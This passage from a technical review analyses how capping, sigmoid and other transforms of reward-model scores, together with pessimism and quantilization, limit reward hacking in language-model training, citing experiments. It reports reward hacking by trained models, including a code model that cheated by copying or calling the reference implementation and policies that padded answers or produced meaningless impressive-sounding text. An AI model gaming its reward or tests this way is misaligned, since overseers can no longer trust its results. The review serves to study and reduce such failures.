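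The limit is tighter when ordinary outputs also earn a substantial reward. If the base policy's average reward is m, then Z is at least e^(m/β), and the factor is at most e^((1 − m)/β). Fu and colleagues average the sigmoid over several reference answers from the base policy. With many references, m is close to one half, because two random answers from the same policy are equally likely to be preferred. At β = 0.1, exploits with a base probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 15%.

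The log-sigmoid has no lower limit, but a similar bound holds. If at least half of the base policy's outputs score above the reference, the factor is at most 2^(1 + 1/β), which is 8 at β = 0.5 and 32 at β = 0.25. The upper limit alone rules out the zero-divergence policies of Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed theorem, since those rely on scores that rise without limit.

Max@k weakens the guarantee. The equivalent transform has a slope of up to k, so the factor can be as large as e^(k/β). For pass@k, Matrenok and colleagues give an equation for the optimal policy's pass rate p, given a base pass rate p₀:

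k(1 − p)^(k−1) = β log[p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p))].

With p₀ = 0.001 and β = 0.5, exploits make up 0.7% of outputs at k = 1 and 15% at k = 8 if only exploits pass. The 15% share is far below what the factor e^(k/β) would allow, because each additional exploit adds less once the policy produces some.

The bound also assumes a single reward for the whole output. An agent that collects a reward at every step can build up a total far above 1. In an example from *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026), the base policy chooses at random between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy picks the rewarded action 88% of the time. It is therefore about 290 times as likely as the base policy to pick that action ten times in a row, and about 83,000 times as likely to pick it twenty times in a row. To keep the guarantee, a developer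 would have to bound the total reward.

The guarantee also fails if the penalty shrinks to zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that, with a bounded reward, the optimal policy then maximizes the proxy reward. A sigmoid delays this result but doesn't change it, because the highest-scored outputs stay the same. A cap does change it, because all outputs above the cap get the same score. The table gives the optimal policy's average true reward in the rare-exploit example.

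| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.84 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Score capped at 4 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.04 | −0.40 |
| Score capped at 3 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 2.65 | 2.73 |

At β = 0.5, the two caps do equally well, and both are far better than the raw score, which yields a true reward of at most about 0.85 at any β. The cap's position determines the true reward when the KL penalty is weak, but it matters less under a moderate penalty because the policy then puts little weight on scores between 3 and 4.

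Comparing a sigmoid with the raw score at the same KL penalty coefficient β can be misleading. The sigmoid's slope is at most one quarter, so it shrinks small differences in score to at most a quarter of their original size, which is like making the penalty at least four times as strong. A fair test compares policies at equal KL divergence.

### The best transform when errors are known

The main objection to flattening is that it discounts true gains as well as errors. To see when flattening is still worthwhile, consider policies that change an output's probability only according to its score. Let g(u) be the base policy's average true reward among outputs with score u. These policies leave g(u) unchanged, so a policy's average true reward is the average of g(U), where U is the score of an output drawn from that policy. The usual formula for the optimal policy then applies with g(U) as the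 reward. The ideal transform therefore replaces each score with the average true reward of outputs with that score.

With independent normal errors, g is the straight line from the shrinkage formula, so flattening the score discards useful information. Consider an example in which the true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If the score is capped at its 99th percentile, training keeps only the top 1% of outputs as the penalty goes to zero, which gives an average true reward of 1.88 at a divergence of 4.6 nats. Training on the uncapped score gives 2.15 at the same divergence.

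In the earlier example with exponentially distributed errors, g stops rising once the score reaches 1, so a cap at 1 is exactly right. In the rare-exploit example, g rises to about 3.1 at a score of 3.4, then falls to −0.2 at a score of 4.5 and −1.7 at 5. The ideal transform there would penalize the highest scores, and no cap, sigmoid or log-sigmoid does that. Estimating g at very high scores requires true ratings of outputs with those scores, and such outputs are rare in ordinary samples.

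Fu and colleagues recommend a transform that rises quickly at first and then levels off, arguing that low scores are safer to optimize and high scores are more prone to reward hacking. This fits the evidence that reward models make more mistakes among high-scoring outputs. But *Chasing the Tail* emphasizes that a strongly optimized policy depends on correct distinctions among the best outputs. If most of a policy's outputs score four points above the reference, a log-sigmoid gives it almost no signal from the remaining differences, whether they reflect real quality or reward-model error. Raising the reference as the policy improves would restore both the signal and the errors in it.

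Fu and colleagues also argue that bounding rewards can steady training. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in their main experiments, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward still to come. Very large rewards make the critic's targets vary widely, which can destabilize training. Bounding rewards could therefore improve results even if the reward model made no errors. They prove that if the reward at each step is below 1 in absolute value, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain steadier training. A much tighter limit applies to a single reward between 0 and 1 given at the end, which contributes a variance of at most one quarter. This limit does not cover the KL penalties that PPO adds at each word or word fragment.

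### Standardizing rewards within a group

A later step in training can undo the flattening. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers each output's probability. The advantage doesn't change if every reward in the group shrinks by the same factor.

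*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates the advantages when seven outputs in a group of eight tie and one scores slightly higher. The top output's advantage is 2.47 and each of the others' is −0.35, however small the difference. Suppose seven outputs score 4 points above the reference and one scores 6 points above it. A sigmoid reduces the 2-point gap to 0.016, but standardization then gives the top output the same advantage as if it had earned a reward of 1 and the others 0.

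*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the harm by splitting each reward into true quality and noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt the same total weight, even when the outputs are about equally good and their rewards differ almost entirely because of noise. Leaving out the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 57.0% to 61.2% with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with exact pass-or-fail rewards in mathematics. These results fit the explanation, although the experiment did not measure the reward model's errors directly. *RAGEN-2* (2026) likewise proves that standardization makes training updates noisier on prompts with little variation in reward.

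Flattening can also let other parts of the reward outweigh the reward-model score. If a developer adds a formatting penalty of 0.1 to sigmoid rewards that differ by 0.016, the penalty dominates the group's standard deviation and therefore the advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes a related case where an agent receives a small extra reward for its predictions. When every attempt in a group fails at the task, standardization cancels the extra reward's small coefficient, so it produces full-sized advantages.

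Transforms still matter after standardization, because standardization preserves the relative spacing of rewards and a curved transform changes it. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that standardization prevents any output in a group of G from having an advantage above √(G − 1), or 2.6 for a group of eight, but that an outlier still affects the rest of the group. Suppose seven outputs score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the reward model gives the eighth a score of 100. The advantages of the outputs that scored 0 and 6 differ by only 0.19. Capping the highest score at 7 increases this difference to 2.6 and lowers the outlier's own advantage from 2.6 to 1.5. A cap helps when one output stands out, but a sigmoid does little when all of the outputs are already on its flat part.

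### What the bound applies to

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart only if the bound applies to each output's reward. Suppose a developer instead bounds the policy's average score, maximizing σ(E[U]) minus a KL penalty. If scores are heavy-tailed, a tiny probability of extreme outputs is enough to bring σ(E[U]) close to its maximum. The policy described earlier raised its average score by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, which puts σ(E[U]) within a millionth of its maximum. No policy can do much better, and one that improved its ordinary outputs would incur a larger penalty. Nearly optimal policies therefore have about the same true reward as the base policy, if true reward is light-tailed.

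Averaging the bounded rewards, E[σ(U)], removes this incentive. The same extreme outputs make up 0.001% of the total and each has a reward of at most 1, so together they can add at most 0.00001 to the objective.

They also warn about goals in which extreme values are real. Profits from trading stocks are heavy-tailed, and clipping a trading agent's rewards removes its incentive to distinguish large gains or losses from even larger ones. For example, a strategy that gains 1 unit 99% of the time and loses 200 units 1% of the time loses about 1 unit on average. If the developer clips each result to between −1 and 1, the strategy appears to gain 0.98 on average. A log-sigmoid with its reference at zero counts large losses almost in full, so it would correctly rate the strategy below not trading at all. But it would also undervalue a strategy with many small losses and a rare, very large gain.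 By contrast, researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues consider this kind of clipping harmless in some cases, such as when the clipped reward isn't the one the designers intend.

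## What experiments with transformed rewards have found

Experiments are needed to determine whether flattening a given reward model's high scores removes more error than real improvement. Most compare a language model trained on transformed scores with one trained on raw scores, using a separate model to judge their answers.

### Log-sigmoid rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested a reward that subtracts a reference value from the score and takes the log-sigmoid of the result. They had derived this transformation as the log of the probability that an answer is good. They used Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot answers, 44,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each set and used prompts from the other half to train a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. The reference value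 was the 85th percentile of scores for helpfulness and the score of a stock refusal, such as "I can't answer that", for harmlessness.

They trained policies with a range of KL penalties and plotted win rates against KL divergence to compare the policies at equal distance from the base policy. The log-sigmoid did better than the raw score at every distance, for both properties and according to both judges. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. The other was a PaLM 2 model that received two answers and picked the better one.

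Win rates would favor this transform even if the reward model made no errors. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to its raw score but less than one percentage point to the win rate. Training on raw scores therefore rewards gains that barely change the win rate. The helpfulness evaluation also used the transform's own reference level, counting an answer as a win only if the larger reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of the base policy's answers. Wang and colleagues say that other percentiles gave consistent results.

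Changes in the answers are better evidence that the transform reduced reward hacking. Policies trained on the raw helpfulness score tended to format answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Policies trained on the log-sigmoid scores did both much less. But Wang and colleagues found the second pattern by searching the outputs of a raw-score policy, so they could have missed patterns that appear only in the log-sigmoid policies' outputs.

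Neither half of the transform helped on its own. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts, because shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw score.

Wang and colleagues then trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together. They compared the sum of the two log-sigmoids with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. An answer counted as a success if it beat the base policy's median on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum did better even at low divergence, where there is little reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues think this is because it favors answers that are good on both properties. Its advantage was largest at high divergence, where the policies trained on raw scores got worse.

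### Sigmoids, caps and rescaling

Fu and colleagues compared a wider set of transforms on a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. Their reward model ordered about 70% of test pairs correctly, and they trained with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. Their method, Preference as Reward, takes the difference between an answer's score and the score of each of ten reference answers, applies a sigmoid to each difference, and averages the results. The table gives results after that pass, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figure is the win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a score out of ten.

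| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Averaged sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

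Training on the raw score badly degraded the model. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace and defense, one policy trained this way produced a meaningless string of impressive-sounding words.

Clipping failed just as badly, even though it limits the reward. The limits depend on the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores, which can keep increasing. Fu and colleagues also tried fixed caps on the raw score, including one at 5. Lower caps led to less reward hacking over two passes through the data. A cap therefore seems to need to be fixed, as the theory of bounded rewards assumes.

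Rescaling by the minimum and maximum did nearly as well as the sigmoid, even though it is linear and doesn't flatten high scores relative to low ones. It divides every score by the range observed so far. If that range is 10 points, this has the same effect as making the KL penalty ten times as strong. Much of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw score could also come from shrinking the reward.

The KL penalty in these runs was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. With the sigmoid, this is equivalent to a coefficient of 0.02 on the raw score near the reference score and 0.28 four points above it, so the sigmoid acts like a penalty that gets stronger as scores rise. In a separate test on untransformed scores, Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the win rate improved. They did not compare the sigmoid with the raw score at equal KL divergence, which would show whether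 the sigmoid does more than limit how far the policy moves.

The guarantee for bounded rewards can't explain the sigmoid's success here, because with a coefficient of 0.005 it allows an exploit to become up to e^200 times as likely as under the base policy, a bound too loose to matter in practice.

The log-sigmoid result is the closest thing to an independent replication of the 2024 experiment. The transform prevented the collapse seen with the raw score, but the policy finished slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval, and its win rate on test prompts fell as its score rose. However, Fu and colleagues used only one penalty strength, a weak one, while Wang and colleagues tried many.

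The curve's position mattered as well as its shape. Centering a sigmoid or the similar tanh function on reference scores gave higher win rates than leaving it uncentered, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. Fu and colleagues also tried a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right. Its slope is about 2,000 times greater three points above the reference score than at it, so it initially favors the highest-scored outputs even more than the raw score does. The policy learned slowly at first and later showed reward hacking, although the reward never exceeded 1.

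### Delaying the decline

Fu and colleagues continued three runs for a second pass through the data to see how long the gains last. Win rates fell for min-max rescaling and for a method that averages the weights of several reward models, but stayed high and fairly stable for the averaged sigmoid. Fu and colleagues conclude that the averaged sigmoid "delays the onset of reward hacking", but two passes can't show whether its win rate would fall later.

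The transform also did little to improve the best policy reached during training, so a developer who could stop a raw-score run at its best point would get a policy of similar quality. With the sigmoid, the win rate stays high for longer, so the stopping point matters less. The training reward also levels off during this period, which developers can use as a signal to stop without running outside evaluations.

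There is reason to expect an eventual decline. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well up to about 0.8, but the relationship weakened above that. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. Training therefore continues to reward higher scores well into the range where they are poor evidence of quality.

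### Other language models and training algorithms

In further experiments, Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with the raw score as the reward on four language models, each with its own reward model, using Anthropic's helpfulness data. With PPO, the raw-score policy's win rate began to fall after about 10,000 steps on the smaller Gemma 2 model and after about 1,500 steps on the 9-billion-parameter version, where it later reached zero. Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed when trained on the raw score. Training with the sigmoid stayed stable on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, both rewards led to gradual improvement.

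Some of these collapses seem to have come from unstable training rather than overoptimization. When the smaller Gemma model was trained with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, its score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell, which is reward hacking. The score then dropped to about 1.7, whereas a policy that was still successfully exploiting the reward model would have kept its score high. The win rate ended at 40%, compared with about 74% for the sigmoid. The sigmoid may have prevented the later drop in score by giving the critic less variable targets.

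The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw-score policy's win rate fell from about 68% to 52%, while the sigmoid policy's fell only to about 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw-score policy finished slightly ahead, at 84% versus 81%. A smaller benefit is expected if much of the sigmoid's effect comes from steadying the critic. GRPO's standardization may also reduce the benefit, because it reverses any uniform shrinking of the rewards within a group.

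DPO, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74% on Llama 3.1 8B, well above both GRPO policies. A developer with ordinary preference data might therefore do better by changing the training method than by transforming the reward.

These results hold for more than one language model, but all the reward models were trained with the same recipe. It is unclear how the sigmoid would perform with a much more accurate reward model or one whose errors have a different cause.

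GPT-5-nano judged these comparisons, and two of the paper's authors checked its verdicts on 200 pairs of answers. One preferred the policy's answer in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three-quarters of the pairs. All the policy's answers came from the run that used the sigmoid, so the check doesn't show whether people would see the same difference between policies trained with the sigmoid and with the raw score.

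### Clipping and ranking with other kinds of reward

Clipping matters less when the reward model is updated alongside the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math, using a reward learned from expert solutions. It updated the reward model three times for every policy update. Each answer can be checked, so accuracy measures true quality directly.

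| Limits on the reward | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| −1 to 1 | 57% |
| −3 to 3 | 54% |
| −5 to 5 | 58% |
| −10 to 10 | 52% |
| None | 58% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about two points either way. No set of limits did better than leaving the reward unclipped, and accuracy didn't rise or fall consistently as the limits tightened. The paper calls clipping a secondary choice once the rest of training is stable. Frequent updates may correct an error before the policy has exploited it for long, in which case clipping would make little difference.

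*LongR* (2026) tested a floor on rewards, rather than a cap, while training a Qwen model to answer questions about long documents. The reward already had an upper limit of 1 but could become extremely negative. Raising every value below −1 to −1 increased the overall score on the LongBench v2 benchmark from 36.2 to 37.0, with small gains in all five subsets. The floor leaves high rewards unchanged, so this result has no bearing on overrated outputs.

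In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) kept the reward model fixed and changed only how training used its scores. Training directly on the scores made images drift toward a dark style. When each image's reward was instead the share of the other images in its group that it outscored, the images drifted much less.

Such a reward is bounded, but it depends on the other images in the group, so it isn't a fixed function of the score. As with quantiles, one greatly overrated image can't dominate an update. However, the reward model's ranking stays the same, so the dark style would still spread if the model consistently ranked dark images first. The comparison also relies on a visible symptom, so it doesn't show how much overall quality improved.

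### A sigmoid that stalled training

A badly placed sigmoid can remove almost all of the training signal. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained image-to-video models to produce more realistic motion. Their reward model learned to distinguish real videos from generated ones. It outputs a logit, a raw score that a sigmoid can convert to the probability that the video is real.

When Ye and colleagues used the probability as the reward, different videos received almost the same reward and training effectively stalled. Using raw logits instead produced clear differences in reward and useful updates. The paper describes this comparison but gives no measurements.

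A likely explanation is that the sigmoid was centered in the wrong place. Its midpoint is a logit of zero, where the reward model rates a video as equally likely to be real or generated. A confident reward model gives most generated videos logits far below zero. Logits of −8 and −6 correspond to probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0025, so a two-point gap in logits becomes a gap of 0.002 in reward. In Fu and colleagues' method, the midpoint is the score of an answer from the base policy, so training starts where the curve is steepest. A log-sigmoid would also have preserved nearly all of the two-point gap, because it is almost a straight line at logits far below zero.

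The algorithm did not reverse the compression either, because Ye and colleagues subtracted the average reward from each video's reward but chose not to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would have scaled the small differences back up to full size.

They used clipped logits in their main experiments, but clipping did not prevent reward hacking. In a test with one reward for short-term motion and no other safeguards, the motion score rose to 91.0, from 85.9 for the base model, but the appearance score fell from 83.7 to 81.6, and the statistical distance between generated and real videos grew from 396 to 503. The complete method adds a reward for long-term motion, couples the two parts of the training loss more closely and keeps retraining the reward models on the latest videos. It scored 87.0 for motion and 83.6 for appearance, with a distance of 402. Without the retraining but with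 everything else in place, the distance was 460.

### Hacked programs and standardized rewards

Sometimes an output that cheats earns the highest reward in its group because every honest attempt has failed. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025, *Kevin*) trained language models to write fast programs for graphics processors. They used no learned reward model. A correct program earned 0.3 points plus its speed relative to a reference implementation, and an incorrect one earned nothing.

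A 7-billion-parameter model often cheated by copying the reference implementation or by writing code that called it when the model's own attempt failed. Baronio and colleagues suggest that these were probably the only programs with a positive reward and that GRPO "disproportionately reinforced" them because it standardizes rewards within each group.

The arithmetic supports this explanation, because it shows that training reinforces cheating most strongly when cheating is rare. A copy runs about as fast as the original, so it earns a reward of about 1.3. If one program in a group of 16 is a copy and the other 15 earn zero, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9, and each failure's is −0.26. If half of the programs are copies and the rest earn zero, each copy's advantage is only 1.

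Capping the reward or passing it through a sigmoid would not change these numbers, because standardization gives the same advantages whether a copy's reward is 1.3 or 0.013. Baronio and colleagues instead switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which could write some correct programs, and gave zero reward to programs that still used the reference library's functions. They did not run the same training without standardization, so their explanation remains untested.

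The stricter checks were necessary even for the stronger model. On tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote only the easy ones and left the computationally demanding ones to the existing library. The remedy in this case was to correct the reward itself.

### Transforms combined with selection

Best-of-N tests transformed rewards more cleanly than training does because no critic or learning algorithm can affect the result. A log-sigmoid changes which answer best-of-N chooses only when the system adds scores. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 191 answers per prompt and chose the one with the best combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores, rather than the raw scores, produced more answers that beat the base policy's median on both properties.

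The best-of-N gain isn't strong evidence that the transform reduces reward hacking. Best-of-191 has a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, while the trained policies that Wang and colleagues compared with it reached about 14. They attribute the gain mainly to better-balanced answers, since selection at such a low KL divergence gives little opportunity for reward hacking.

Balashankar and colleagues question whether that balance is always desirable, because summing log-sigmoids heavily penalizes an answer that does poorly on any one property. In their own best-of-4 experiment, they got better results with the opposite kind of curve, an exponential that gives more weight to the highest scores.

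A concave curve can also lead to strong selection. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of an output's quantile. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of an output at quantile u by a factor proportional to u^(1/β). The result is the same distribution as best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, so β = 0.1 gives best-of-11 and β = 0.01 gives best-of-101. The logarithm flattens differences among the top outputs, but a weak enough penalty still concentrates the policy on them. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), whose own reward is the quantile itself or a transform of it, cites this link between the logarithm and best-of-N and describes its optimal policy as an approximation to best-of-N. It also notes that estimating quantiles adds noise to training.

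The evidence for max@k is still theoretical. Matrenok and colleagues derive the optimal policy for max@k when quantiles replace raw scores, but no one appears to have tested a concave transform with max@k and a learned reward model. The comparison between training on the mean and on max@k is also missing. It could be run with both raw scores and log-sigmoids, giving four policies to compare at equal KL divergence. It would need a judge independent of the reward model and runs long enough that quality starts to fall with at least one objective.

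## Penalizing uncertain scores and softening selection

A transform of the reward gives outputs with the same score the same value, so it can't favor the one whose score is more reliable. Developers can favor that output if they also estimate how wrong each score might be. Without that estimate, they can select less aggressively, so that overrated outputs that were rare before selection remain rare after it.

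### Equal scores, unequal uncertainty

In the shrinkage example, the error had a standard deviation of 0.5 for the familiar output and 2 for the unusual one. If both outputs score 3, a cap, a sigmoid or any other function of the score gives them the same reward. Subtracting one standard deviation of the error from each score gives 2.5 and 1, so the familiar output wins. Shrinkage would also rank the familiar output higher, with estimates of 2.4 and 0.6, but it requires knowing how true rewards vary.

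Pessimism replaces each score with a cautious estimate of this kind:

L(y) = U(y) − c s(y),

where s(y) measures the uncertainty in the score and c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the penalty is large enough to keep L(y) at or below the true reward V(y) for every output. If w is the output with the highest L and t is the truly best output, then

V_w ≥ L_w ≥ L_t = V_t − (V_t − L_t).

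The chosen output therefore falls short of the best one by at most V_t − L_t, the amount by which the cautious estimate understates the best output's value, so overestimates of bad outputs no longer matter.

When the best output is unusual, the penalty greatly understates its quality, so an excellent answer with a new approach can lose to a routine one. Pessimism fails altogether when s(y) is small for the overrated outputs. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that a penalty proportional to the size of the error can do arbitrarily badly, even when a developer knows the size of every error exactly.

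### Ensembles and shared errors

The earlier way to measure uncertainty was to train several reward models and see how much their scores differed. A developer can subtract a multiple of this spread from the average score, or use the lowest score instead.

Using several reward models helps only with errors that differ between them. Suppose that model j's error on an output is S + eⱼ, where S is the same for every model. S cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so their disagreement gives no information about S. Averaging the scores of m models divides the variance of the eⱼ terms by m if they are independent, but leaves S unchanged.

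Five reward models that learned a preference for length from the same annotators might score the padded egg answer 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. The penalty for disagreement would be tiny, although the true reward is 0.6. In such cases the ensemble loses little true improvement but also gives little protection against reward-model error.

*From Curiosity to Caution* cites experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. It also argues that ensembles are expensive, since a good reward model can cost about as much to train as the language model it is built on.

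### Prediction error as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a penalty that needs only one reward model. In reinforcement learning, curiosity methods give an agent a bonus for reaching situations that a predictor network predicts poorly. The paper reverses this idea by lowering the scores of outputs that are hard to predict.

The method takes the internal representation that an early part of the reward model produces for each answer. A smaller network learns to predict this representation on ordinary answers from the base policy, without human labels. When the system selects among N answers, s(y) is the squared difference between the predicted and actual representations. Calculating it takes about as much compute as calculating the score.

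In the experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered math and reasoning questions. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, so the harder MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard sets test whether the penalty works on unfamiliar questions. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any N and the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, peak | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, peak | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, peak | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
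|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Accuracy still fell 1.5 percentage points after its peak, according to the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as rising throughout. The paper also reports a relative gain of 15.5%, which compares the method's peak with the ordinary reward model at N = 512. The gain is 9.6 points when both are at N = 512 and 3.3 points when both are at their peaks.

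On the two harder sets, accuracy was highest when the system ignored the reward model's score and returned the answer the predictor rated most familiar. Including the score made selection worse, so subtracting a penalty from it was not enough to compensate for a reward model this poor.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to follow a row of hash marks. In one example, a long, wrong answer that lacked this ending ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone and 996th with the penalty. According to the paper, many answers to easy problems contain the right number but don't follow the required format, and the penalty filters them out.

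The method is sensitive to how well the predictor learns. Predictors that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones, but their accuracy at N = 512 was lower (78.4 to 80.2%, compared with 81.3 to 82.2%). A predictor that is too capable also reproduces the representations of unusual answers, so its error no longer identifies them. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own representation worked much worse, with accuracy at N = 512 never exceeding 74.9% at any penalty strength.

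### What the theory behind the penalty assumes

In the paper's theory, each answer is a list of normally distributed features, and true reward is a linear function of a few of them. The reward model weights these features correctly but also weights irrelevant ones. The predictor learns only from answers in which the irrelevant features are zero, so its error on a new answer measures how large they are. If the penalty on this error is strong enough, the selected answer falls short of the best of the N answers by less than a fixed amount on average, however large N becomes.

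For example, suppose the score is V + f and the penalty is |f|, where V is the true reward, f is an irrelevant feature, and the two are independent and standard normal. Answers with a positive f then have a penalized score of V, and answers with a negative f have a penalized score below V. Among 100 answers, about fifty have a positive f, and the winner's true reward is at least as high as the best of these. It is therefore at least 2.2 on average, compared with 1.77 for best-of-100 without a penalty and 2.51 for a perfect selector.

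Ordinary best-of-N also keeps improving in this setting, but more slowly, so the theory doesn't explain the decline in the experiments. The theory also differs from the experiments in that its predictor never sees misleading features during training, while the real one learns from the base policy's ordinary answers. If many of those answers are padded, the predictor learns to reproduce padding and the penalty no longer detects it.

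### Training a pessimistic reward model

A developer can also build the caution into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimize

(average score of best-of-n outputs) − (average score of reference outputs) + w × (loss on the human comparisons).

The reference outputs come from a policy that imitates the training data. The first two terms lower the scores of the outputs that best-of-n currently selects, and the last term penalizes changes that would make the recorded human choices less probable. After each update, best-of-n selects again using the revised scores and training lowers the scores of those outputs too, so scores stay high only where the comparisons support them.

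Xu and colleagues used n = 64 and tested the result on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1-billion-parameter policies and reward models. A larger Qwen model judged each summary against a human-written one. The table shows results for policies trained with PPO on the ordinary and pessimistic reward models.

| Reward model | KL penalty in training | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
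| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic one produced a policy that wrote good summaries despite moving very far from its starting point. A large divergence therefore does not by itself mean that the outputs are bad. However, the best pessimistic result beat the best ordinary one by only 0.6 points. Using both safeguards (third row) was too cautious and gave a win rate 4.2 points below that of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

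In a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, the model that labeled the training comparisons also scored the results, so true reward was known. The pessimistic reward model led to a score of 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

The pessimistic reward model also did better than the ordinary one in best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, but its lead in win rate shrank from 9.8 percentage points at n = 16 to 2.6 at n = 128. The ordinary model's win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.2% over this range, so these results can't show whether pessimism prevents a decline at larger n.

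Xu and colleagues prove that selection with their reward model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy whose outputs the comparisons cover well. They assume that the reward model can represent the true reward, which rules out the misspecified models of Bastani and colleagues. The bound is also loose because, for scores between −R and R, it contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 22,000 at R = 5.

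The method fails when the human comparisons contain the error. If few comparisons include padded answers, training can freely lower the score for padding. But if annotators often preferred padded answers, lowering that score makes their choices less probable, so the last term of the objective penalizes the correction.

### Drawing from the top scores instead of taking the highest

Soft best-of-N is a form of the soft selection used in the robotics experiments. It draws N outputs and picks output i with probability

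exp(U(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(U(yⱼ)/β).

This method ranges from ordinary best-of-N when β is very small to a random draw when β is very large. As N grows with β fixed, the result approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, if Z is finite. At β = 0.5, that policy returns the padded egg answer 24% of the time, compared with 96% for ordinary best-of-64.

Soft best-of-N gives up true reward whenever higher scores mean better outputs, as in the Gaussian example. With many samples, it also fails where the KL-penalized policy fails, such as when β is too small in the earlier example with 0.1% exploits.

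Quantilization ranks the base policy's outputs by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. An output's probability either becomes zero or is multiplied by 1/q, so exploits that make up a fraction p of the base policy's outputs can make up at most p/q of the selected ones. At q = 0.05, exploits that make up 0.1% of the base policy's outputs can make up at most 2% of the selected ones, however high they score.

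| Fraction kept, q | Upper limit on exploits | Exploits in the example | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 15% | 2.61 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 83% | −0.94 |

This is equivalent to capping the score at the threshold for the top fraction q and breaking ties at random. A developer can choose q with only a rough idea of how common exploits are in the base policy, whereas setting the cap directly requires knowing the score at which errors start to dominate.

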